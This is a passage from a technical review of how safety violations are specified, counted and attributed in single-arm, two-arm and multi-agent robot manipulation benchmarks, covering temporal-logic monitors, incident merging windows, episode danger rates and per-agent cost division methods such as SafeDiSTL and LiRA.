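$$\big(\text{on}(\textit{jar},\textit{table})\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{closed}(\textit{jar})\big)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}\,\text{intact}(\textit{jar}).$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "always", and "intact" means upright and not dropped. $\mathbf{W}$ is the "weak until", which means the jar must stay on the table until it is closed, but the robot never has to close it. The "strong until" would also require the robot to close the jar, so a robot that did nothing would break the rule when time ran out. Peng and colleagues avoid the strong until because they want safety rules to cover what the robot did wrong and failure to finish to be recorded elsewhere.

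Before the episode starts, a program compiles each part of the formula into a monitor, a finite automaton that is in one of a few states and moves between them according to fixed rules. At every time step, the simulator checks whether the jar rests on the table and whether its hinge is closed, and these two facts determine the monitor's next state. The order rule needs three states, which Peng and colleagues do not name.

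| Current state | Jar closed | Jar open and on the table | Jar open and off the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | go to Cleared | stay | go to Rejected |
| Cleared | stay | stay | stay |
| Rejected | stay | stay | stay |

At the start, the jar is open on the table and the monitor is in Waiting. The monitor stays in Waiting while the robot approaches and pushes the lid. When the hinge closes, the monitor moves to Cleared, and from then on the robot may lift the jar. If the robot instead lifts the open jar at step 100, the monitor moves from Waiting to Rejected. If the robot then puts the jar back and closes it at step 150, the monitor stays in Rejected, because no transition leads out of that state.

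A separate monitor with two states checks that the jar is intact and moves to its own rejected state if the jar tips by more than 30 degrees or falls. The safety cost at each step is 1 if either monitor is in a rejected state. A Jar episode can last 2,000 steps, so lifting the open jar at step 100 would produce a cost of 1 for about 1,900 steps, even if the mistake took two seconds. The sum of these costs would mainly measure how early the mistake happened. Peng and colleagues instead give each episode a single verdict.

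*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses monitors that can reset after a violation. It checks policies on LIBERO and a version of RoboCasa, again with one arm. One of its rules requires a stable grasp from when the robot picks up an object until it lets go. If the grasp slips, the monitor records a violation, waits until a stated recovery condition holds and then returns to its starting state. It can then record a later slip as a new event, unlike a monitor with a permanent rejected state.

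The jar monitor also has a gap. It stays in Cleared once it gets there, so the robot could close the jar, reopen it and carry it open across the room without breaking the order rule. A simpler formula, requiring the jar to be either closed or on the table at every step, would catch this and need no memory, since it depends only on the jar's current state. An order rule is necessary only when the current state doesn't show what happened earlier. For example, a gripper that has touched raw meat may look clean, but it must not touch a clean bowl until someone has washed the gripper.

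The verdict also depends on which facts the monitor receives. Peng and colleagues treat an object as dropped when it falls to within about 5 cm of the floor, so a jar that slips from the gripper and lands upright on the table does not count as dropped, however hard it lands. The damage model in OopsieVerse would register that impact, but it cannot express the requirement that the jar should have been closed.

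The cost in a constrained Markov game depends on the current state and action, so rules that depend on earlier steps fit less neatly. Peng and colleagues solve this by adding the monitor's state to the environment's state. Accumulated force needs to be added too, and so does health if a rule depends on it. A policy that can't observe these values may have no information about how close it is to a violation.

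### What changes with two arms

In a handover, both grippers must briefly hold the same object. A rule that no arm may touch an object the other is holding would flag every successful handover, so the designer has to distinguish intended from unintended contact.

One option is to drop a rule when the task requires the behaviour it forbids. Fan and colleagues remove a limit on tilting a held object when the robot has to slide a bottle into a wine rack. They drop it for the whole episode and acknowledge that this can miss violations in other phases. In a handover, dropping the contact rule for the whole episode would allow the right gripper to ram the object at full speed on its approach.

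Rules can instead change from phase to phase. Deng and colleagues have GPT-4o, a vision-language model, choose which steering costs apply at each stage, and their prompt includes an example in which one arm passes an apple to the other. The cost against tearing applies when both grippers are closed and the apple is high above the table. The cost against gripper collisions applies when the left gripper has closed and risen but the apple is still low, which means the grasp has failed. Neither cost applies while the left gripper holds the apple and the open right gripper moves in, when a collision between them seems most likely. A safer design would forbid contact between the grippers throughout, allow the right fingertips to touch the apple once the handover begins, and limit the force of that contact.

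Two grippers holding a rigid object can also push or pull against each other. Let $f_L$ and $f_R$ be the forces that the left and right grippers exert along the line between them, with rightward forces positive. The object's motion along that line depends on the sum $f_L + f_R$. The internal force, $(f_L - f_R)/2$, squeezes or stretches the object without moving it. If each gripper pushes inwards with 150 N, the sum is zero and the internal force is 150 N, so the object may crack even though no position in the simulator changes.

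The rules described above differ on this case. The tearing rule in SafeBimanual doesn't detect it, because the distance between the gripper tips has not changed. The 200 N ceiling in SafeVLA-Bench also misses it, because no single contact exceeds 200 N. The damage model in OopsieVerse does detect it, because it adds the magnitudes of the forces, so opposite pushes don't cancel. An object with default settings would bear a load of 300 N and lose 27 points of health per step, so its health would reach zero in four steps.

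A designer could also compare the grippers' commanded positions with their actual positions. If each arm's controller acts like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 N per metre, a force of 150 N holds each gripper 7.5 cm short of its commanded position, so the commanded distance between the tips is 15 cm smaller than the actual distance. The steering cost against tearing uses planned positions, so it could penalise this conflict even though the detection rule would miss it.

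Rules on the order of steps become joint constraints when different arms perform the steps. For example, the right arm may have to close a jar before the left arm carries it. The left arm breaks the rule if it lifts the jar too early, but it may have lifted on schedule while the right arm was late. The right arm could also break the rule alone, by knocking the open jar off the table.

The handover itself needs such a rule, which a designer could write as

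$$\text{holds}(\textit{left},\textit{apple})\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{holds}(\textit{right},\textit{apple}).$$

The left gripper must hold the apple until the right gripper has it. The monitor has the same three states as the one for the jar, and starts once the left gripper has picked up the apple. It moves to Rejected if the left gripper opens too soon, but also if the left gripper does everything correctly and the right gripper knocks the apple out of it. Its record would show the rule and the time step, but not which arm caused the breach.

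## Counting time steps, incidents or episodes

After a monitor has marked each time step as safe or in violation, a researcher has to choose what to count. The multi-agent suites add up a cost that is usually 0 or 1 at each step, so their totals count violation steps. Other benchmarks count separate incidents, or episodes with at least one violation. These methods can give counts as far apart as 1 and 260 for the same robot motion.

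### One trace under several counts

Suppose that two arms work side by side for 300 steps, numbered 0 to 299, at 20 steps per second, under a rule that they must not touch. They touch at steps 40–49, 53–60 and 200–201. Let $v_t$ be 1 if the arms touch at step $t$ and 0 if they do not, with $v_{-1}=0$. The number of violation steps $N$ and the number of incidents $I$ are then

$$N=\sum_{t=0}^{299} v_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad I=\sum_{t=0}^{299} v_t\,(1-v_{t-1}).$$

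The first sum adds 1 for every step of contact. The second adds 1 only when contact begins, so each unbroken run counts once. The episode is violating if $N$ is at least 1, and the time in violation is $N$ times the step length. The last column of the table shows the results for the same motion at 40 readings per second, where the contacts fall at steps 80–99, 106–121 and 400–403 of 600.

| Unit | 20 readings per second | 40 readings per second |
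|---|---|---|
| Violation steps | 20 | 40 |
| Time in violation | 1 s | 1 s |
| Incidents | 3 | 3 |
| Incidents, merging gaps of up to 5 steps | 2 | 3 |
| Longest unbroken run | 10 steps (0.5 s) | 20 steps (0.5 s) |
| Time to first violation | 2 s | 2 s |
| Violating episodes | 1 | 1 |
| Steps in violation if the monitor never resets | 260 | 520 |

Sampling twice as often doubles the number of violation steps but does not change the number of incidents, which is still three. A step count therefore means little without the sampling rate, and a simulator may have more than one. In the single-arm benchmark of Peng and colleagues, the robot receives 20 commands per second while the physics engine advances 120 times per second. One second of contact is therefore 20 steps when counted by commands and 120 when counted by physics steps. Multiplying the count by the length of a step removes the difference,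 as it does for accumulated force.

Incident counts are less sensitive to the sampling rate, but they can still change with it. Faster sampling may detect that the arms separated for a few milliseconds in the middle of a contact, and sampling only every fourth step could miss the touch at steps 200–201.

Published results for the multi-agent suites are mostly average total costs, so readers cannot tell from them how many collisions or excursions occurred. For example, 20 violation steps could be one push lasting a second or 20 separate taps.

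### Time near a violation

A graded cost has a similar ambiguity. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has 66 scenarios built in RoboTwin, the two-arm simulator, and includes a rule on the distance between the arms. Its monitor computes a margin $q$ for each rule. For the distance rule, $q$ is the distance between the arms minus the minimum safe distance. A negative margin is a violation, and a margin between zero and a threshold $\epsilon$ is a warning. The cost rises as the margin falls below $\epsilon$, so the cost can rise without a violation.

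Suppose the warning threshold $\epsilon$ is 5 cm and the cost at each step is the number of centimetres by which the margin falls below it. A pair of arms that goes 5 cm into the warning zone for one step accumulates a cost of 5, and so does a pair that stays 1 cm inside it for five steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore also report risk exposure time, the number of steps at which at least one margin is below its warning threshold. This time would be 1 for the first pair and 5 for the second.

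Risk exposure time counts every step the arms spend inside the warning zone, whether or not a violation occurs. If the arms in the 300-step trace were inside the zone at steps 35–65 and 195–206, the risk exposure time would be 43 steps, only 20 of which were violations. The measure also includes close passes that never became contact, which is useful for comparing a policy that keeps its distance with one that avoids contact by luck. But a task such as a handover requires the arms to come close together, so some of its warning time is unavoidable.

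### Monitors that never leave the violated state

On the 300-step trace, a monitor with a permanent rejected state, like the one for the jar, would mark all 260 steps from 40 to 299 as violations, although the arms touched at only 20 of them. The count would be the same if the arms touched only at step 40 or stayed in contact from then until the end.

The resetting monitors of Huang and colleagues can instead count both violations and steps in violation. (Huang and colleagues then divide both by the number of opportunities for a violation.)

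Both counts depend on what qualifies as recovery. Suppose a resetting monitor for the two arms returns to its starting state at the fifth consecutive step without contact. The three-step gap at steps 50–52 is too short to reset it, so the monitor stays in violation from step 40 to step 64, and again from step 200 to step 205. It counts 2 violations and 31 steps in violation. Unless papers state the recovery condition, a reader who saw 31 in one paper and 20 in another could think the same motion was two different ones.

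### Merging contacts into incidents

Simulated contacts often break briefly and resume. Two arms that press against each other can bounce apart for a few steps, and counting each unbroken run separately would make every bounce a new collision. A merging window avoids this by grouping contacts separated by short gaps into one incident. In the trace, the gap of three steps lasts 0.15 seconds, so it seems reasonable to count the contacts on either side as one collision.

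The window should be defined in seconds. At 20 readings per second, a five-step window merges the first two contacts. At 40 readings per second, the gap between them is six steps long, so the same window leaves them separate, and the merged count in the table rises from 2 to 3 although the arms move in exactly the same way.

Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, tested how much the window matters. The study introduced faults, such as a slipping grip, into a simulated task in which a single arm picks up a block and puts it down elsewhere. A monitor checked 240 times per second for contact forces above 3,000 N and for blocks that had left the permitted workspace. An incident began with the first unsafe reading and ended after 15 consecutive steps (about 0.06 seconds) without one.

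Violations occurred only when the fault sent the arm towards targets beyond its reach. With the largest error, the monitor recorded 124 raw detections, 2 incidents and a total duration of 602 steps. With smaller errors, when a language model planned the task, it recorded 62 detections, 1 incident and 301 steps. Joy recounted the incidents with windows of 1, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 60 steps, and the number did not change.

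This was an easy test, because a window can change the count only if the record has gaps shorter than the window, and Joy attributes the stable counts to violations that continued without interruption for hundreds of steps. The 300-step trace would have been a harder test. At 240 readings per second, its short gap is 36 steps long, so Joy's windows of 1 to 30 steps would give 3 incidents and the 60-step window would give 2. The result therefore supports the incident count for an arm that stays out of bounds, but it helps little in choosing a window for two arms that knock together.

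The three numbers from Alpha are also hard to interpret. A monitor that checked every step of an unbroken violation should produce about 300 detections in 301 steps, but Joy reports 62, or roughly one every five steps, so the monitor presumably logged only some of its readings. The condition with two incidents has exactly twice the detections and twice the duration of the condition with one. Because the monitor opens a separate incident for each unsafe condition, the two incidents may have happened at the same time. In that case, 602 would be about 301 steps of simulated time counted twice.

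Two arms could easily produce such an overlap. If their grippers and their elbows touch at the same moment, a rule for each pair of parts gives two incidents, while a rule for the arms as a whole gives one. (Whether each arm should also be charged is a separate choice.)

A researcher who has saved the trace can try many window lengths to check whether the choice changes the count. Here, any window from 0.15 to 6.9 seconds gives 2 incidents. A count that is stable over such a wide range is more convincing than one that depends on a particular setting.

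Some monitors also ignore violations shorter than a minimum duration. Huang and colleagues use brief persistence windows to suppress simulator noise, along with grace periods and timeouts. A filter that required contact to last three steps would delete the touch at steps 200–201, even if it was the hardest blow of the episode. This is a risk for rules on force, because a hard blow may last only a step or two.

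### The share of dangerous episodes

Deng and colleagues count episodes, which avoids the problem of merging. Their danger rate is the share of episodes with at least one of the five unsafe two-arm interactions, such as a collision between grippers. They ran 100 episodes per task for three policies on eight RoboTwin tasks. Their method for steering the arms away from danger lowered the average danger rate from 43.9% to 25.0%.

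The danger rate, which is the share of episodes with any unsafe interaction, fell by about 19 percentage points, or 43% of its original value. The abstract describes this as an 18.8% reduction in unsafe interactions, but the number of interactions could have fallen by more or by less. If the method cut the collisions in every dangerous episode from ten to one, the danger rate would not change. It would also stay the same if each remaining collision lasted ten times as long.

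The danger rate is especially insensitive when most episodes are dangerous. On a task in which the arms place a pair of shoes, the rate for RDT-1b, a large pretrained policy for two-armed robots, fell from 90% to 56%. If unsafe interactions occurred independently, with an average of $\mu$ per episode, the danger rate would be

$$D = 1-e^{-\mu}.$$

Under this assumption, the average number of interactions fell 64%, from about 2.3 to 0.8, while the danger rate fell only 38%. Real interactions are probably not independent, because one collision can knock an object into a position where it causes another. The calculation only illustrates how much a high danger rate can understate changes in the number of interactions.

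Averaging over tasks also hides differences between them. For the same policy, dangerous episodes fell from 2 in 100 to none when the arms handed over a block. This task offered almost no room for improvement, but it counts as much towards the average as the shoe task.

The chance that an episode contains a violation also depends on the episode's length. If a policy has a 20% chance of a violation in each 300 steps, independently of what happened before, its chance of at least one in 600 steps is 36%. Two benchmarks with different episode lengths can therefore report different danger rates for equally safe robots. The number of incidents per minute would be the same for both.

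### When the definition of a collision changes

No choice of unit can correct a poor definition of $v_t$. In *Successful but Unsafe*, a study of robot navigation, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested agents that follow written instructions through simulated buildings. When they counted every forward movement that the simulator had shortened because of an obstacle as a collision, 41.7% of the agent ETP-R1's successful episodes contained one. When they counted only forward commands that moved the agent less than 0.1 mm, the figure was 6.4%.

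Both definitions were applied to the same episodes. The simulator lets agents slide along a wall after hitting it, so most collisions did not stop the agent, and the second definition missed them. A rule that detected collisions between two robot arms only when an arm stalled would similarly miss one arm scraping along the other.

Pham and colleagues also found that violation steps and incidents can move in opposite directions. They turned off sliding and added a safety filter that blocks risky forward movements. For another agent, ETPNav, collision steps fell from 21.1 to 3.0 per episode, but separate collisions rose from 2.15 to 2.51, because the filter had broken long periods of pushing against a wall into several short contacts. Merging contacts within 12 actions of each other brought the filtered counts below the original ones, though a fair comparison would also merge contacts in the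 original runs. Pham and colleagues recommend reporting both steps and incidents, which seems right for robot arms too.

### Whether to stop at the first violation

Peng and colleagues measure the time to the first violation from the moment the robot first touches an object that matters for the task, and express it as a share of the time left in the episode. If one of the two arms in the trace first touched such an object at step 30, the first violation would come 10 steps into the remaining 270, or at 3.7%. Measured from the start of the episode, it would come at 13.3%.

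Timing violations from first contact changed the interpretation of the results for SmolVLA, a small pretrained policy tested without further training. On the cabinet tasks, its violations seemed to come about 40% of the way through the episode. Measured from first contact, they came at 0%, because the policy broke the rule as soon as it touched anything. It had seemed to stay safe for longer only because it was slow to reach the objects.

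An average time to first violation leaves out the episodes that had none. A policy that violates a rule in 2 of 100 episodes, both times at step 10, has a worse average than one that violates it at step 200 in all 100. The average is misleading unless it is reported with the share of episodes that had a violation.

A benchmark could also end each episode at the first violation. This would not change the time to that violation or the share of episodes with a violation, since both depend only on what happened up to that point. Other counts would change, as in the 300-step trace, which would end at step 40 with 1 violation step instead of 20 and 1 incident instead of 3.

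The direction of the bias depends on the denominator. The arms touch at 6.7% of the steps in the full trace, but at 1 step of 41, or 2.4%, in the shortened one. For a policy whose only contact is a one-step brush at step 40, stopping early raises the share from 0.3% to 2.4%. Stopping early can also inflate the total number of incidents if the researcher fixes the number of simulated steps. If every episode followed the trace, 3,000 steps would hold ten full episodes with 30 incidents, or 73 shortened episodes with 73 incidents.

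Early stopping also hides dangers that come late in a task. If the arms often brush against each other while reaching for an object, few episodes will reach the handover, and the benchmark will provide little evidence about how safe the handover is.

Stopping at the first violation avoids counting later violations that may be consequences of it. An arm that knocks over a glass at step 40 may push the pieces around for the rest of the episode, so that one mistake produces hundreds of violation steps. Many physical robots also stop when they detect a collision, so the simulated motion after that point would not occur on them. A policy whose training episodes always ended at the first violation would have no experience of what to do next, so its later behaviour may be a poor measure of its normal competence.

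Running each episode to the end is a better default than stopping at the first violation, because the full record includes what happens afterwards and researchers can still cut it at that point. Peng and colleagues also let their episodes continue, so that a violation does not decide whether the robot completes the task.

### Matching the unit to the harm

The right unit depends on how the damage accumulates.

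| Harm | Suitable unit | Value in the 300-step trace |
|---|---|---|
| Wear from arms rubbing together | time in violation | 1 s |
| A motor overheating while an arm pushes against the other | longest unbroken run, in seconds | 0.5 s |
| Dents from repeated knocks | incidents, with the peak force of each | 2 or 3 |
| Damage that can happen only once, such as a shattered glass | violating episodes and time to first violation | 1 episode, 2 s |

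These matches are approximate. A motor that has not cooled since the last push may overheat sooner, so the longest run understates the risk when pushes come close together. The first violation involving a fragile object may be too gentle to break it, and a later one may do the damage. Fan and colleagues' severity index addresses this second problem by scoring each episode by its worst violation, but it measures repeated damage poorly because ten equally hard blows score the same as one.

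Counting incidents instead of time steps can reverse a ranking. Of the two hypothetical Shadow Hand policies, the one that rests the forefinger just beyond its limit has ten times as many violation steps as the one that throws the finger against its stop, but only one incident compared with five. The incident count ranks the policies more sensibly if the limit is meant to prevent damage from impacts, while the step count is better if the concern is strain from holding the finger in a bad position.

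For collisions between two arms, incidents with their peak forces are probably the most informative unit, and time in violation is a useful addition because arms can also jam. A benchmark does not have to choose one unit in advance, because anyone with the values of $v_t$ can compute every count in the first table. For a 300-step episode, these values take up 300 bits per rule, less than 40 bytes. Peak forces also require the contact readings.

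## Charging a violation to one agent, a pair or the team

When two arms touch, a benchmark can record one violation step for the team or one for each arm. Counting per arm turns the 20 violation steps in the 300-step trace into 40, although the motion is the same. The choice also affects training, because each agent learns from the costs the benchmark assigns to it.

### Three forms of cost

Papers on safe multi-agent learning write the cost in three ways.

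| Form | Cost at step $t$ | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Own-action cost | $C^i(s_t, a_t^i)$ | one per agent |
| Joint-action cost | $C^i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ | one per agent |
| Team cost | $c(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ | one for the team |

Gu et al. and Ji et al. use costs that depend on an agent's own action, while Zhu et al. use costs that depend on the agents' joint action. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026), a method in which agents warn one another of predicted hazards, starts from a single cost for the whole team.

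The difference matters for a collision that neither arm causes alone. For example, two grippers might be 5 cm apart, and each can either wait or advance 3 cm toward the other during one time step. A 2 cm gap remains if only one advances, but they collide if both do. The cost should therefore be 1 when both advance and 0 otherwise.

If each gripper's cost depends only on its own action, the two costs cannot produce this pattern within the step. Advancing is safe when the other gripper waits, so each gripper's cost for advancing has to be 0, and the total is then also 0 when both advance. A designer could charge each gripper for advancing whenever the gap is below 6 cm, but this would add a cost in three of the four combinations of actions, only one of which is dangerous.

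An own-action cost can still register the collision one step later, because the next state shows the grippers in contact. This is usually good enough, but it misses a collision if it happens on the last step of an episode or if the grippers separate before the next reading. Computing the cost from the positions after the step avoids this delay.

A joint-action cost can express the collision directly, but the designer must still decide whether to charge the left gripper, the right gripper or both. Zhu and colleagues define the team's safety cost as the sum of the agents' costs, so charging both grippers counts one collision twice. A team cost of 1 avoids the double count but doesn't show which agents were involved.

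Adding up individual costs works well when the total harm is the sum of each agent's contribution. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, study buildings that share a limit on electricity use. Each building's consumption depends on its own state and action, and the total load is the sum. They assume that no agent's action affects another agent's state, which they acknowledge excludes multi-robot coordination. Two arms that can collide violate this assumption because each can push the other.

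### Counting one contact several times

Suppose three arms, A, B and C, work around one table, and A and B touch for 10 steps while C stays clear. The contact adds 10 to the total if the benchmark counts the steps in which any arms touch, and also 10 if it counts the touching pairs at each step. It adds 20 if the benchmark charges each arm involved and sums the charges, and 30 if it charges all three arms for the team's violation and sums those.

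The table also covers two more crowded cases, in which all the contacts happen during the same 10 steps.

| Method | A touches B | B touches both A and C | All three touch one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team indicator | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Touching pairs | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Sum over the arms involved | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Sum of copies to all arms | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Average over all arms, charging only those involved | 6.7 | 10 | 10 |
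| Average over all arms, with copies | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The pair count is the only measure that distinguishes all three cases. The others either reach their maximum early or never change. If the concern is damage to arms, however, the sum over the arms involved may be better, since the second and third cases both put three arms at risk.

Some of these totals also depend on the number of idle arms. If a fourth arm stands idle while A and B touch, the sum of copies rises from 30 to 40, and the average that charges only the arms involved falls from 6.7 to 5. A benchmark that reported this average would make a team look safer when an idle arm was added. The team indicator and the pair count stay at 10.

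If a benchmark logs which pair is in contact at each step, anyone can compute all six totals from the log. A published total isn't enough to reconstruct the log, since a total of 30 could come from any of the three cases.

### The same peg controlled by 2 agents or 14

The problem is worse when several agents share one body, because the number of agents can change while the hardware stays the same. In the two-arm peg task, a researcher can divide the 14 joints between 2 agents or among 14. The same motion, with the peg past its permitted depth for 50 steps, could occur under either division.

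| Handling of the cost | 2 agents | 14 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One team cost | 50 | 50 |
| Copied to every agent and summed | 100 | 700 |
| Copied to every agent and averaged | 50 | 50 |
| Charged to one agent and summed | 50 | 50 |
| Charged to one agent and averaged | 25 | 3.6 |

Summing copies of a cost that every agent receives makes the 14-agent policy look seven times as dangerous, while averaging a cost that only one agent receives makes it look seven times as safe. The lifting task has the same problem. *Safe Multi Agent Robosuite* lists versions of it with two, four and eight agents, so the distortion there is at most fourfold.

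The published wording does not make clear which row applies to the peg task. The cost formula has no agent index. For a walking task, the website of Gu and colleagues gives a cost of 1 "for an agent" when the robot gets too close to a wall or topples over. Several agents control that robot, so the phrase could mean one of them or each of them.

A researcher can check how the code counts a violation by replaying one recorded motion under the two-agent and 14-agent divisions and comparing the logged totals. If the 14-agent total is seven times as large, the code is summing a copy of the charge for each agent. If it is one-seventh as large, the code is averaging a single charge over all the agents. Equal totals don't show which method the code uses, but that ambiguity doesn't affect this comparison.

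Papers also differ in how they combine agents' costs. According to Patel and Truong, SafePO, a collection of algorithms and tasks built on Safety-Gymnasium, averages the agents' costs at each step and adds up these averages over the episode. Yang, Jin and colleagues also constrain the team's average cost in their DeCOM framework, whereas Zhu and colleagues use the sum. For a team of $n$ agents, the sum is $n$ times the average, so a policy can appear safe under one measure and unsafe under the other. Patel and Truong report a mean final cost of 12.30 for Co2PO on a set of speed-limit tasks. For a team of six agents, an average of 12.30 would meet a budget of 25, but the equivalent sum of 73.8 would exceed it.

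Averaging is the better convention if the code copies the cost to every agent, because it recovers the team cost and removes the effect of the division, but it is a poor one if the code charges only the agents involved. Papers therefore need to state which agents receive the cost and how the per-agent costs are combined.

Even a consistent total does not make different divisions of a robot fully comparable. According to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation for its walking and running robots, users can divide the same robot in various ways, but the designers set speed thresholds by experiment for only eight typical combinations. Users who choose another division must also choose a threshold.

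### Effects that no single agent explains

One way to find out who contributed to a violation is to change one agent's action at a time and see how the cost changes. This fails for the two grippers that advance into the same gap. Compared with both waiting, the cost stays the same if either gripper advances alone but rises by 1 if both advance.

Zhu and colleagues call the missing part non-separable safety coupling. Let $\Delta_{\text{joint}}$ be the change in expected cost when several agents change their actions together, and $\Delta_i$ the change when only agent $i$ does so. The coupling is

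$$\Delta_{\text{coupling}} = \Delta_{\text{joint}} - \sum_i \Delta_i.$$

The formula was introduced to study attackers who falsify several agents' observations at once, but it applies to any group of agents. Its costs include those expected later in the episode. In the two-arm examples below, each accident has a cost of 1 and no later consequences.

| Change from both arms keeping still | Left arm only | Right arm only | Both arms | Coupling |
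|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each gripper advances into the gap | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each arm reaches through the same glass | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Each arm lifts its end of a full tray | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The coupling is positive in the gap because the danger arises only when both arms move. It is negative for the glass because one arm can break it alone and the second adds no further harm. The tray has the largest coupling of the three because each arm's correct action, lifting its end, spills the contents unless the other arm lifts at the same time.

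The tray also shows why own-action costs work poorly in cooperative manipulation. A cost for lifting would penalize the agents even when they correctly lift together, but without one the spill would be permitted. Within a single step, the total cost is a sum of terms that each depend on one agent's action, so there is no coupling between agents. Coupling can enter only through later states, for example when the tilt becomes visible.

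When the coupling is not zero, the agents' separate effects do not add up to the joint effect, and someone has to choose how to divide the difference. For the gap between two grippers, an equal split seems natural because their movements are interchangeable, but less so if one gripper was following its planned path and the other had strayed.

### Dividing a team cost by influence

*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) proposes a way to divide a team cost during training and argues that an equal penalty can leave a team stuck. In its example, three robots are pushing a large payload that is about to hit an obstacle. One robot should push it sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. If all three receive the same penalty, the two that were pushing correctly also learn to stop.

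The method starts with a margin, such as the distance between payload and obstacle minus the required clearance. A negative margin is a violation. The method scores an episode by the depth of its worst violation, adding to the score only when a violation gets deeper than any before it, and only by the difference. If the payload is 1 cm, then 3 cm, then 2 cm too close at successive steps, the method adds 1, 2 and 0 cm, which gives the worst depth, 3 cm. Staying 3 cm too close for another hundred steps would add nothing.

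The method then divides each instalment. It differentiates the episode's margin through the simulated physics to find how strongly a small change in each agent's action would have affected it. For agent $i$ at step $t$, call the size of this effect $z_{i,t}$. With $N$ agents and an instalment of $\Delta c_t$, the agent's charge is

$$\tilde c_{i,t} = N\,\Delta c_t\,\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_{k} z_{k,t}}.$$

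If the three robots have effects of 6, 3 and 1 when the instalment is 2 cm, their charges are 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6. The average is still 2, so the division preserves the team cost. The algorithm also uses the undivided cost to decide whether the team is over budget. Dividing the cost therefore changes what each agent learns from without changing how many violations the benchmark counts.

Zheng and colleagues compared the method with MAPPO, which ignores cost, and with Gu and colleagues' two algorithms, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO. In the task closest to manipulation, three disc-shaped agents push a square package around obstacles on a flat surface. Zheng and colleagues trained each method six times with different random seeds and tested every resulting policy on 500 starting positions for each number of obstacles. The table gives safe success, the share of episodes in which the package reached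 the goal without a violation.

| Method | One obstacle | Two obstacles | Three obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiSTL | 35.6% | 16.2% | 3.5% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 7.0% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| MACPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MAPPO | 8.8% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL's safe success rate was about five times that of MAPPO-Lagrangian and four times that of MAPPO. With three obstacles, its advantage was 1.3 percentage points, less than the standard deviation between its training runs (2.3 points). It also kept the package clear of the obstacles in 17.4% of episodes, compared with 21.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

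These comparisons change several parts of the algorithm at once. The best evidence that the division itself helped comes from a test that kept the instalments but split them equally. With one obstacle, the better of two equal-split versions had a safe success rate of 5.6%. It avoided violations in 75.3% of episodes but reached the goal in only 8.4%, which fits the prediction that equal penalties make a team stop working.

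The result did not carry over to every task. In a road traffic simulation, six agents controlled how many vehicles entered a shared central region. SafeDiSTL completed 71.4% as many trips as MAPPO and nearly eliminated overloading. Splitting the same instalments equally raised this to 78.6% as many trips and also kept time above the limit below 1% of MAPPO's. Knowing each agent's influence seems to have been unnecessary there, perhaps because the regions have similar roles. In a third task, four agents had to stay within communication range while moving through narrow passages. SafeDiSTL's safe success rate was 43.9%, compared with 32.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

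None of the tests involves a robot arm, a hand or a grasp. Contact may be especially difficult because the method needs derivatives of the physics, and a small change in an arm's command can decide whether the arm hits something. The pushing task used a smoothed model of contact. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating the derivatives from repeated simulations when they are not available from the physics, but this would take more computation.

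The measure also does not account for direction. An arm that strongly pulls an object away from an obstacle can affect the margin as much as one that pushes it closer, and would then receive the same charge. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The quantity $z_{i,t}$ is therefore closer to a measure of how much an agent can change the outcome than of how much it contributed to it.

### Dividing a penalty by what it costs each agent

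*Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) divides a shared penalty for a different purpose. In its example, two delivery robots meet at a narrow corridor, one with an urgent package and one with nothing to carry. Either could give way, but the team loses less if the empty robot gives way. The paper's method, Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation (LiRA), learns to put more of the penalty on the agent that can adapt with the least loss to the team.

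Each agent trains on its own reward minus a weighted version of the shared cost:

$$r_i^{\text{eff}} = r_i - N\lambda\rho_i c, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_i = 1.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a penalty weight that rises when the team exceeds its budget, and $\rho_i$ is agent $i$'s share. With two agents and equal shares, each subtracts $\lambda c$. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, one subtracts $1.6\lambda c$ and the other $0.4\lambda c$.

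To choose the shares, the algorithm pauses training and makes several copies of the current agents. It trains each copy for a few updates, measures the sum of the agents' original rewards, and estimates how changing the shares would affect that sum. It then discards the copies, adjusts the shares and resumes training. This takes considerable extra simulation; in the main building-energy setting, each adjustment uses eight copies with two updates each, followed by ten updates of the real agents.

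Cao and colleagues tested LiRA on four tasks with between 3 and 400 agents: building energy, inventory control, harvesting a common resource and driving. LiRA had the highest average total reward in all four. With three buildings, the average total reward rose from −16,870 with equal shares to −14,510 with LiRA. Excess electricity demand stayed almost the same (28.44 and 28.73 kWh) and within the budget of 28.76 kWh.

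In one building episode, two buildings were often too cold, so reducing their air conditioning saved electricity and made them more comfortable. LiRA assigned them shares of 0.395 and 0.387, and assigned 0.218 to the third building, which tended to be too warm. The shares reflect how easily each building could cut its demand, so they don't show that the first two buildings caused most of the excess.

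The driving task is the closest to collision avoidance. Four cars had 0.89 safety events per 1,000 steps under LiRA and 1.02 with equal shares, against a limit of 1.00. The standard deviation across six training runs was 0.41 for LiRA and 0.34 for equal shares, so this is weak evidence of a safety benefit. The gain in total reward was 29%, but it also varied widely between runs. In the inventory task, one of the two costs stayed above its budget under LiRA.

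None of the four tasks involves manipulation, and there is a more basic reason to doubt that LiRA would help two cooperating arms. The corridor example depends on the robots having different rewards. In the constrained Markov game, the arms share one reward. Let $J$ be its expected total, $C$ the expected team cost, and $\nabla_i$ the derivative with respect to agent $i$'s policy. In the well-behaved case, with a smooth concave $J$, a smooth convex $C$ and a binding budget, the best joint policy satisfies

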